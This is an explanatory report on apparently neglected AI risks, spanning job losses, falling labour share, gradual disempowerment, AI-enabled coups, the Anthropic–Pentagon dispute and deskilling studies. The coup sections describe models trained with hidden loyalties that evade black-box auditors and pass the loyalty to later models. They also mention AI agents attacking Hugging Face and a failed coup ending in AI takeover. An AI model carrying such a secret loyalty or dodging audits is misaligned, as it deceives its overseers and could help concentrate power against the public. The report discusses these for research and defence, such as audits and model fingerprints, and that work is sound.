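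Forecasters disagree mainly about which tasks AI will be unable to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts the many economists who expect new jobs to replace old ones, as after the Industrial Revolution, with the many AI researchers who expect mass unemployment. A weaver who lost work to a machine could move to a task that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can, displaced workers will no longer have that option. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects net job losses below 2–4% over five years and thinks the outcome depends on whether companies build tools to replace workers or to help them.

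### Help for people who lose their jobs

Job losses are among the most widely discussed effects of AI. More than half of the American technology companies that reported results for the third quarter of 2026 mentioned AI and labour together in calls with investors. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) adds that 16% of workers in an OECD survey were very or extremely worried about losing their jobs to AI within a year, and another 40% were worried to some degree. In September, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026), whose members come from national parliaments, adopted a draft resolution on AI and work.

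Governments also have institutions for this danger. They pay unemployment benefits, run job centres and can spend more in a recession. These measures would help a clerk who needed six months to find similar work, but would help less if the occupation had disappeared. Siddarth and Zaremba concede that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed and propose broader measures, including wage-loss insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when someone has to accept lower pay.

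Existing support works worst for beginners. Unemployment insurance generally requires a work record, so a graduate who can't find a job often gets nothing. Layoff counts also miss these graduates because they were never laid off. Employers who stop training juniors benefit immediately, while the resulting shortage of experienced staff appears years later and partly at other firms.

The transition as a whole is therefore not neglected, but help for people trying to start a career probably is. Testing several kinds of help against one another would be a useful next step. For example, paying employers $10,000 towards each of 5,000 first jobs would cost $50 million, a fifth of the OpenAI Foundation's initial commitment. Comparing the subsidized applicants with similar unsubsidized ones would show whether the subsidy created jobs or paid for hiring that would have happened anyway.

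### Income from work and from ownership

American employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, from a peak of about 58% in 1970. With gross domestic income at about $33 trillion a year, that drop is worth roughly $2.8 trillion annually. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income.

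AI can't explain most of that fall, which began half a century before anyone used a chatbot at work. Economists blame older technologies, imports from countries with lower wages, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very profitable firms with few employees. But the decline has recently sped up. Another official series, which measures labour's share differently, started at about 65% after the Second World War. It had fallen to 57.7% by early 2020 and 54.1% by early 2026, according to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026). Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) gives 52.8% in September, which means about two fifths of the whole decline has come since 2020.

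AI could be contributing without replacing anyone. Companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres, which raises the profits of technology firms that employ few people. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about six times as much profit as the retailer Walmart in 2025 with less than a tenth of the staff. These profits could shrink if competitors entered the market or the building boom ended. Lower pay in skilled work would have a more lasting effect, and it wouldn't show up in unemployment figures. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that computer science graduates may still find jobs, but at lower salaries than they expected.

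Labour's share is also only a rough measure of inequality between people, because a chief executive's salary counts as labour income and the profits that fund a retired teacher's pension do not. Some of the decline in labour's share comes from accounting, because partners in law firms and hedge funds increasingly receive their earnings as business profits. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, an American research group, thinks this explains only part of the fall and that the main reason is workers' lack of bargaining power.

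Inequality has an enormous literature and whole political parties devoted to it, but much less work has gone into rules for a world in which wages stop being most people's main income. Siddarth and Zaremba list some candidates: heavier taxes on capital, public funds that own shares (like those of Norway and Alaska), and payments that rise automatically when labour's share of income falls. An automatic rule is attractive because legislators could agree on it now, while nobody knows who will win, and it would cost little if the shift never came.

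Replacing lost labour income by taxing corporate profits would require large tax increases. Pre-tax corporate profits in the United States are about $4.4 trillion, or 13.2% of gross domestic income, so raising the tax on them by one percentage point would bring in at most $44 billion a year. If labour's share of gross domestic income fell by one point, replacing it would take $330 billion a year. That would mean raising the tax by seven or eight points, even if no company moved its profits abroad. A country without large AI companies would have little AI profit to tax, even if many of its citizens had lost income to foreign AI systems.

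Economists and lawyers know how to study these design problems, but few donors have paid for this research. Preparation for a large and lasting shift of income is neglected, though less so than before May 2026. Experts take the danger seriously. The Delphi panel gave inequality and unemployment the same chance of causing a catastrophe as power centralisation, assuming pragmatic measures are in place. The work most likely to be missing is on how poorer countries could share in the gains, and on taxes that a foundation with a stake in an AI company might not want to promote.

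### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why firms and governments serve people now. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Firms and governments also depend on people. A firm needs workers, and it needs customers who earn wages. A government needs taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than elections to keep institutions useful to people, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

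AI then becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people, and competition speeds up the replacement. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to one that doesn't. A government that keeps human analysts and soldiers fears falling behind its rivals. People have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which makes the next replacement easier.

Suppose a country that once raised most of its revenue from taxes on pay now gets 80% of it from a few companies that run AI systems. The finance minister can fund either a school or a power line to a new data centre. When workers supplied the revenue, educating them was also an investment in future taxes, but now the power line brings in more. The minister asks an AI system which project would do more for the budget, and it answers honestly and correctly that the power line would. Even though the system has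 no hidden goals and obeys every instruction, the school still loses out, and a minister who chose it anyway would have less to spend the following year.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Rulers who don't need to tax their citizens can more easily ignore them, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. With AI, rulers might not need a human army. Courts and laws could also become so complicated that citizens couldn't understand them without AI.

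Kulveit and colleagues object that the obvious remedy, taxing the companies and paying everyone an income, would make people depend on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, so trouble in the economy would spread to politics and culture instead of being corrected there.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The process doesn't require anyone to plan a seizure of power, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in human extinction.

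Today's employment figures can't refute the argument. The paper uses a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Rising pay in 2026 would therefore fit both this forecast and an optimistic one, which makes the argument hard to test.

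### Would people let it happen?

One premise of Kulveit and colleagues' argument looks weaker than it did. The official series show a long decline in labour's share of American output, whereas they wrote that it had stayed near 60% for over a century. Either citizens began losing influence decades before AI, or governments' responsiveness to them doesn't follow labour's share very closely.

Other evidence also suggests that votes can protect people who supply little labour. Retired people do hardly any paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions. Norway has earned a lot of money from oil and remained a democracy, helped by a parliament and courts that were already strong before the oil income began. Neither case is a full test, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the Norwegian state still needs its citizens as teachers, soldiers and taxpayers.

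Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' argument for leaving out conflict. He writes that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who fear that a sound bank will fail, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Workers who expected to become useless could organise years before it happened. American voters punished the governing party over living costs in November 2026, when unemployment was close to 4%.

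This is a good objection to the idea that decline will be smooth and inevitable. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects the reaction itself to cause some of the worst disruption. Resistance also depends heavily on timing, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a protest is safest while the police include people who might sympathise. People have a great deal of power if they resist early, but they may have little if prosperity keeps them content until AI runs the economy and the security services.

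*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate and tax AI. Taxing AI might even do less damage than taxing workers, who may respond by working less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that dependence on AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, as passengers do when they depend on a pilot but keep their say over aviation law.

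Kulveit and colleagues would answer that formal rights can survive after they stop mattering. A parliament that relies on AI to draft, explain and enforce its laws may still vote but be unable to tell whether anyone carried out its wishes. The argument from voting is strongest where citizens can still check and replace the AI systems their government uses, and weakest in dictatorships, where citizens have no such vote to preserve.

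Ownership might also keep people influential. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, they would have income that didn't depend on officials' goodwill, and shares can carry votes. But owners can lose power while keeping their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, whom industrial entrepreneurs overtook. Small shareholders seldom control a company today, and a state that no longer feared its citizens could confiscate their shares. A public fund with elected trustees would spread ownership more evenly, but it would also rely on the state to respect its own rules.

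### What a small field could usefully do

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own. Each measure gives up some of AI's economic value, so companies would try to evade it, and countries that refused it could grow faster. Such rules would probably need international agreement, which would be slow and difficult to get.

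Research is a more promising place to begin. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much income goes to AI systems, how many major corporate decisions they make and how complicated laws have become. Another simple measure would be the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages, since finance ministries already have the figures. Political scientists could test the central claim against history by checking whether governments that came to need fewer workers or soldiers later took rights away. If they usually didn't, the case for worrying would be much weaker.

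So few people study gradual disempowerment that one more historian or economist could change what the field believes. It is neglected in that sense, and the harm would be permanent if the argument is right. The evidence supports funding several small teams from different disciplines, but not yet moving hundreds of people from work on other AI risks, because nobody can say what most of them would do.

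## Do power grabs and weak institutions get less attention than they warrant?

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone seeking power, but someone might also use AI deliberately to take control of a country quickly and then keep it. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, whether by army officers or by a president who refuses to leave office. Mature democracies almost never have coups, partly because a plotter needs so many people to go along, and AI could replace many of them.

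### How AI could remove the checks on a coup

A very small group can start a coup. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, according to 80,000 Hours. Groups this small win when the rest of the armed forces don't stop them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do in order to end up on the winning side. In a long-established democracy, officers expect one another to defend the elected government, so a plotter would have to change many people's minds.

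Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which AI could make that unnecessary:

| Mechanism | How it works | Check it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Military and government AI systems obey a person instead of the law | Soldiers and officials who refuse, delay, resign or report an unlawful order |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone trains a model to serve them secretly, and others then deploy it | Buyers, inspectors and commanders who would reject a system they knew to be disloyal |
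| Exclusive access | A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves | Rivals, courts, legislators and journalists who could otherwise understand the plan and resist it |

If a president ordered the arrest of opposition legislators, some police officers would refuse, and others would stall or call a journalist. Drones and robots trained to obey the head of state would do none of these things. The president wouldn't need to hide that they were trained this way, because obedience to the commander-in-chief sounds like ordinary military discipline until the orders become illegal.

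An AI model with a hidden loyalty would suit a person or group that does not command the army, such as a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. The model would do its normal work for years, so the ministries using it would have no reason to remove it. It could also help build later models and pass the loyalty on to them.

Exclusive access matters most if AI begins to automate AI research, because the first company to do this might pull far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders could then have the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers, lawyers and strategists, with no employees who might object. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group with a large lead in hacking could also break into other people's military AI systems and disable them or turn them against their owners.

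### What researchers know about hidden loyalties

Researchers can already study hidden loyalties in the laboratory. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can train simple hidden loyalties into open models, and that auditors who see only inputs and outputs miss them. They also mention a widely used model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A model might pick up such a habit without anyone intending it, so this is weak evidence that anyone planned it, but it does show that a model's answers can lean towards one person's views.

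Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties vary in how broad the conditions that activate them are, from a single code word to the model's own judgement of the whole situation, and in how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. A model that leaks one file whenever it sees a certain phrase is narrow on both counts, while one that looks for any chance to help its secret master and works out for itself how to do so is broad on both. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* maps existing research onto this range and finds that the research covers only part of it.

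The broad kind would be far more useful in a coup, but it may be harder to create. A developer can examine the training data, test the model in thousands of invented situations and study what happens inside it. This access helps defenders, provided the developer isn't the one planting the loyalty. An outside auditor may not get the same access, and an auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the model being inspected could miss what that model is doing.

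### Competition and weak oversight

Competition can lead developers to cut safety even when nobody wants a disaster. In a hypothetical case, two companies share a market equally. If either tested for three more months, the chance of a $500 billion disaster would fall by one percentage point, which is worth $5 billion to society. But a company can't lose more than its own value, say $100 billion, so the tests are worth only $1 billion to it. A company that tests alone loses $2 billion in sales to its rival. Each company therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, although each would be $1 billion better off if both tested.

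A law that bound both companies would solve this, which may be why the Delphi panel expected practical measures to cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half. But states have no government above them to impose such a law, and a country that slows its military AI programme has to trust its rivals or find a way to check on them. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who give a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. If armies rush, they may field these weapons before anyone has decided who can command them or looked for hidden loyalties.

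Regulators could slow the race, but they need staff, information and independence. They compete with companies that pay specialists far more. They learn about the newest models largely from the companies that make them, and outside investigators such as METR need a company's permission to examine its models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a reason to be lenient with American companies, because it also has to defend them against foreign regulation. Independence matters even more when the danger comes from the government, because an agency head whom the president can dismiss is badly placed to investigate how the president uses AI.

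### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company's own rules can restrain a government. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, a contract that Anthropic and the Pentagon signed in 2024 and renewed in 2025 barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would use commercial AI within the limits of American law, regardless of the supplier's policies.

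Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the limits. Hindustan Times' *Tech giant Anthropic vs Pentagon over how much AI can be used* gives his reasons. Officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that current AI is too unreliable. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) emphasises that keeping a person in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, also has political value, because a person can refuse to fire on a crowd.

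Competition weakened Anthropic's position because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers and so had little need to accept Anthropic's conditions. An American official said in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop their ordinary restrictions for Pentagon work, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon and Anthropic clash over AI weapons and surveillance safeguards* (2026). One of the three had also accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

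In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Claude in its projects. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only a reasonable concern about risk, not hostile intent. The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

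They also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

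If the September ruling stands, it creates a problem for anyone who hopes AI systems will refuse to take part in a coup. A model that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and an army that regards refusals as a defect will buy models that don't refuse. The Pentagon also has a fair point that a company able to veto military operations would hold a great deal of power that no voter had given it.

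Legislation would address both concerns, because elected representatives would set the limits and the same limits would apply to every supplier. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF complains that Congress has left Americans' privacy dependent on which companies are willing to help with mass surveillance. The Pentagon promised to obey the law, but the law permits much of what worried Amodei.

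### Why 80,000 Hours moved the risk up its list

Since 2016, 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for people choosing a career, but its main article on the subject dealt with AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. In 2025 it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. It had previously listed "stable totalitarianism" as a less established concern. It wanted its new article on power grabs to focus on the scenarios it thought most urgent, including ones in which the new rulers would not be totalitarian in the usual sense. By 2026 its website menu listed extreme power concentration second among its core problems, ahead of engineered pandemics and war between great powers.

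Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the profile that sets out the case. She argues, in part, that if AI systems could become capable enough to seize power for themselves, they could also seize it for whoever controls them. Anyone who takes AI takeover seriously therefore has reason to worry about people using AI to seize power, a danger that would grow if researchers learned how to make AI obedient.

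Hadshar thinks open power grabs would probably combine with two other processes. The owners of AI might become so rich that governments depended on them more than on voters. People might also no longer be able to see what was happening, because they relied on AI advisers that subtly favoured the companies that made them. Each process would make the others easier, since wealth buys political influence and confused citizens can't organise. The resulting regime could be unusually hard to remove because strikes and uprisings would have lost most of their force.

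She acknowledges that much of this is uncertain. The specialists she consulted disagree about which of the three processes matters most. Manipulation of what people know may be crucial, but it is the least studied. She gives weight to the common-sense view that handing the future to a few people would be wrong, and calls the more specific arguments about how harmful it would be "more brittle". A new ruler might be benevolent, or might have little reason to repress people who couldn't threaten them. Someone who controlled one government would also still be far from controlling the world, although a coup in the United States or China could bring them closer.

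80,000 Hours (2025) similarly says that closer study might show the problem to be less pressing, or that progress on the other problems on its list might leave little of this one to solve. Although it ranks the problem highly, it suggests that most people keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because the field has few tested projects and clumsy work could do harm. That supports adding a few well-chosen people soon, and many more only if their work goes well.

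### Who works on it and what they propose

*Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions* (2026) estimates that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full time, mostly at Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. 80,000 Hours' figure of a few dozen also includes people who spend only part of their time on it. Some of them work at organisations better known for other subjects, such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Institute for Law & AI.

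Formation Research has concentrated on hidden loyalties for now. *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* describes the organization's plan to build models with a known hidden loyalty and use them to test detection methods. This is a sensible place to start, because nobody can tell how good an audit is without testing it on a model known to be disloyal.

Funders have begun to support work on extreme power concentration. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. In 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications in 12 areas. Longview expected typical grants to provide $100,000 to $2 million a year for six to 18 months. Ten one-year grants of $500,000 would exceed the earlier round.

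The main proposals try to restore the checks that AI would remove:

- **Rules on military and government use.** Lawmakers could require several people to authorise important actions, divide command of autonomous weapons so that nobody controls too many, and make officials keep their exchanges with AI systems as public records. Inspectors and legislative committees could then examine what officials had asked the systems to do.
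- **AI that follows the law.** Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders and to report them. Longview points out that it isn't clear what a system should do when an order looks valid but a court would probably overturn it.
- **Audits for hidden loyalties.** Developers could log all their training data and register a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A ministry could use the fingerprint to check that it had received the same model that the auditors examined. It wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the auditors had missed.
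- **Shared access.** Developers could give legislatures, courts and auditors the same capabilities that the executive has, and democracies other than the United States could build more data centres.

Many of these safeguards would be useful even if no one ever planned a coup. An audit trail, for example, would also help catch a foreign spy or an official who used AI to harass a former spouse. These other uses might make the rules easier to pass.

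### Is the danger too speculative?

Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and three things would have to happen before anyone could. AI would have to do the work of many soldiers and officials, one group would have to control it, and everybody else would have to fail to stop them. If each of these had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. At 2% each, it would be 0.0008%, a thousand times less. No one has the evidence to choose between these figures, and the events aren't independent, because more capable AI would make the other two more likely.

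Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay divided. AI progress could level off, or competitors could keep up with the leader. Voters, journalists and today's powerful people would fight to keep their influence. People plotting to seize power might also be afraid to rely on AI that could turn on them, and the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 makes that fear reasonable.

The last point is less comforting than it sounds. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a reckless plotter would try anyway, and would have to give the AI a lot of power with few people supervising it. A failed attempt at human dictatorship could therefore end in AI takeover.

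Because parts of the case are speculative, it makes sense to prefer precautions that require few resources and have other uses. But waiting for clear proof could mean acting too late, since a legislature is unlikely to pass rules about who may command an automated army once a leader controls it.

### Don't political scientists already study this?

Scholars have long written about coups, dictatorship and the separation of powers. Some study "coup-proofing", the methods rulers use to protect themselves from coups, such as setting up rival armed forces that watch one another. Hadshar herself said in a December 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that people working on AI can draw on centuries of thought about checks and balances.

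Much of this knowledge assumes that a plotter needs other people's cooperation. *Extreme Power Concentration: A Map and Research Directions* notes that democracies rely mainly on professional norms, the government's legitimacy and the number of officials who can block a decision. Each of these works by influencing people. A norm against firing on civilians doesn't protect them if the weapon is controlled by an AI system that hasn't been trained to follow it. Engineers would have to build the norm into the system, and lawyers would have to decide exactly what it requires.

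Longview says that most of its 12 areas already have active research communities, but that these communities need to take the likely progress of AI more seriously. The missing work is therefore mostly bringing knowledge from one field into another. A scholar of military coups who spent a year with AI engineers might contribute more than someone who started from nothing, and Longview offers to pay for such moves.

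### Would the remedies hold?

The people most likely to abuse AI may be able to remove the safeguards against it. A president can dismiss inspectors, and a chief executive can order staff to turn off logging. Training AI to obey the law won't help much if a captured legislature changes the law first. Courts are slow and can disagree. Nearly six months passed between the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the August ruling, and a second court then reached the opposite result on the other designation.

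Safeguards can still help if removing them is difficult and visible. A plotter who has to dismiss three independent inspectors warns everyone else while officers and officials can still resist. Technical controls spread across several organisations are harder to remove than one company's promise. These safeguards work better against plots that take months than against a sudden seizure by someone with an overwhelming lead in AI. Hadshar accepts that in the extreme case, whoever held that lead might decide what happened next.

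Research could also help someone seize a country by describing in detail how to do it, and public alarm could convince rivals that they must move first. Hadshar recommends work that plotters can't easily use, such as audits and transparency rules. Even these need care, and Longview warns that a government could use controls on training data and model files to dictate the views built into companies' models.

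### Safety through central control

Several proposals for making AI safer would put it under the control of fewer people. If there were only one developer, it wouldn't need to cut corners to stay ahead. If only one organisation had models that could design a pathogen, terrorists would find it much harder to get hold of such a model. For these reasons, some people have called for a single national or international project.

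Such a project would also be a prime target for a power grab. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, the United States, fearing China, merges its AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. One company supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, which quietly favour that company. A few years later, the company's executives can steer every major decision without breaking into any system.

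How to weigh these dangers depends on how likely and how bad each one is. Suppose central control lowered the chance of an engineered pandemic from 2% to 1%, but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 3%. Central control would be worthwhile only to someone who thought the pandemic more than twice as bad as the dictatorship. People who expect the dictatorship to last for centuries will probably disagree on this with people mainly concerned about deaths in the next decade.

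Giving many organisations access to the most capable models makes it harder for one of them to dominate, but it gives criminals more places to steal them from. Stricter government supervision can stop a company's leaders from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

Some measures avoid most of this conflict. Audits make it harder for either people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. Stronger security at AI companies concentrates power a little by slowing the spread of capabilities, but it also stops insiders from planting hidden loyalties. 80,000 Hours expects the overall effect to be good. If a central project went ahead, its founders could give the legislature, the courts and independent auditors their own access to it from the start. That would keep some of the benefit of having few developers without limiting knowledge of what the AI is doing to a few people.

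### How far the case for neglect holds

The possible harm is very large and perhaps permanent, but nobody has a reliable probability for it, since the Delphi panel's 18% wasn't an estimate for coups alone. The gap in attention exists mostly for bad reasons. The danger is new, no customer will pay to prevent it, and the officials and executives who could prevent it would have to limit their own power. A better reason is that careless work could backfire, so the field shouldn't grow as fast as funding allows.

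The answer depends more on how many people are already helping. If returns are logarithmic, moving 50 of the roughly 1,000 people in alignment and control to join a dozen working on AI-enabled power grabs is worthwhile as long as power grabs have more than about 3% of the weight of alignment and control. But if 500 judges, civil liberties lawyers and legislative staff already do equally useful work against the same danger, the threshold rises to about 55%.

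The lower figure fits audits for hidden loyalties, since a constitutional lawyer's ordinary work doesn't help find flaws in a model. Rules for the command of autonomous weapons are a similar case. Armies and arms-control groups have long worked on the dangers these weapons pose to civilians and soldiers, but few ask whether one commander could turn the weapons on the state. Both areas look clearly neglected, and both have projects a small team could begin now.

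Limits on government surveillance are closer to the higher figure. EFF and many other groups have worked on them for decades, and the main obstacle is a shortage of votes in Congress. Competition between developers also gets plenty of discussion, but it has produced few binding rules, and California lets each company write many of its own rules. More research on this competition would add little. Regulators would add much more if they had enough specialists to set a common standard and the legal right to inspect the models.

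## What other AI risks are said to be overlooked?

Power grabs are one of many dangers that could arrive close together if AI speeds up research. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technical progress in ten years. Governments would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including what rights AI systems should have and who may claim resources in space.

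### A century of progress in ten years

The argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By March 2025, AI models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. Once AI systems did as much research as people, total research effort would grow at nearly the AI rate.

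MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a thousandfold increase in AI research effort would be enough to produce a century of progress in a decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Research effort would reach that level in ten years if it grew about 2.5 times a year, so their conclusion holds even if growth is far slower than 25-fold a year. The conclusion depends more on whether AI can do the full range of research work and how far extra thinking can make up for slow physical tests. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development.

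People's thinking would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century's events squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

### Which problems can wait

One reply is that people should concentrate on making superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, do what they intend. They could then ask it to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will add little if AI can soon search much faster. They think work should start now in these cases:

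- The problem arrives before AI that can solve it. For example, AI that can mislead voters may come before AI that can help govern its use.
- The opportunity to act will disappear. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules become precedents. Rival countries might also agree to share power while neither knows who will win, because a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources may be worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having them all. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.
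- Early work changes who gets help from AI, when they get it or how good it is. If purchasing rules keep officials from using the best models, even excellent advice won't reach them.

Very few problems can wait under this test. MacAskill and Moorhouse give nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences as examples of ones that can, though they would still like a few people to study them. The test also doesn't show whether anyone knows what to do about a problem.

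Of five risks that people often call overlooked, researchers can already measure two, lost skills and emotional dependence, and mainly need money for longer studies. Two others, the loss of shared knowledge and the mistreatment of AI systems, have no agreed measure. The fifth is decisions that could last for centuries. Some concrete rules for these could be drafted now, but nobody can estimate how much good they would do.

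### Lost skills

People keep a skill by practising it, and handing a task to AI removes some of that practice. Someone used to getting an answer in seconds may also find unaided work more tiresome, and so ask the AI again.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten conference papers from 2025 on cognition and mental health, less than 0.5% of that year's papers on AI safety. Their search probably missed some relevant work, because its only terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". A paper about pupils who learned less mathematics could easily contain none of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the technical documents of seven families of AI models and found that companies paid these threats little attention.

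The clearest evidence of short-term harm comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could ask an AI assistant for help with a series of problems, while others worked without AI. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The effect size in the table is the difference between the groups' scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

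| Experiment | Correct after using AI | Correct without earlier AI | Effect size | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the effect was less than half as large. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

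How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have lost interest once they no longer had help. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

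Other experiments give mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which earlier AI use did no detectable harm once the assistant was removed, and modestly helped less educated participants. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a trial in which high-school pupils with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse on a later test without it. A version of the AI that guided pupils through the work removed most of the harm.

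Adults learning new skills may face a similar problem. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial of nearly 1,000 consultants who were learning data science. Those with AI did better on the tasks but were worse at answering technical questions about what they were meant to have learned.

The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. The best-known study comes from Poland, where 19 experienced doctors began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. But the study wasn't randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

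A larger Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Given the margin of error, the odds of finding one could still have fallen by about a quarter, compared with the Polish estimate of 31%. Pedersen and colleagues counted a slightly different kind of growth and, like the Polish study, didn't randomise the order. Their results still make a large loss of skill among experts less likely, and the greater danger is probably that beginners never learn the skill.

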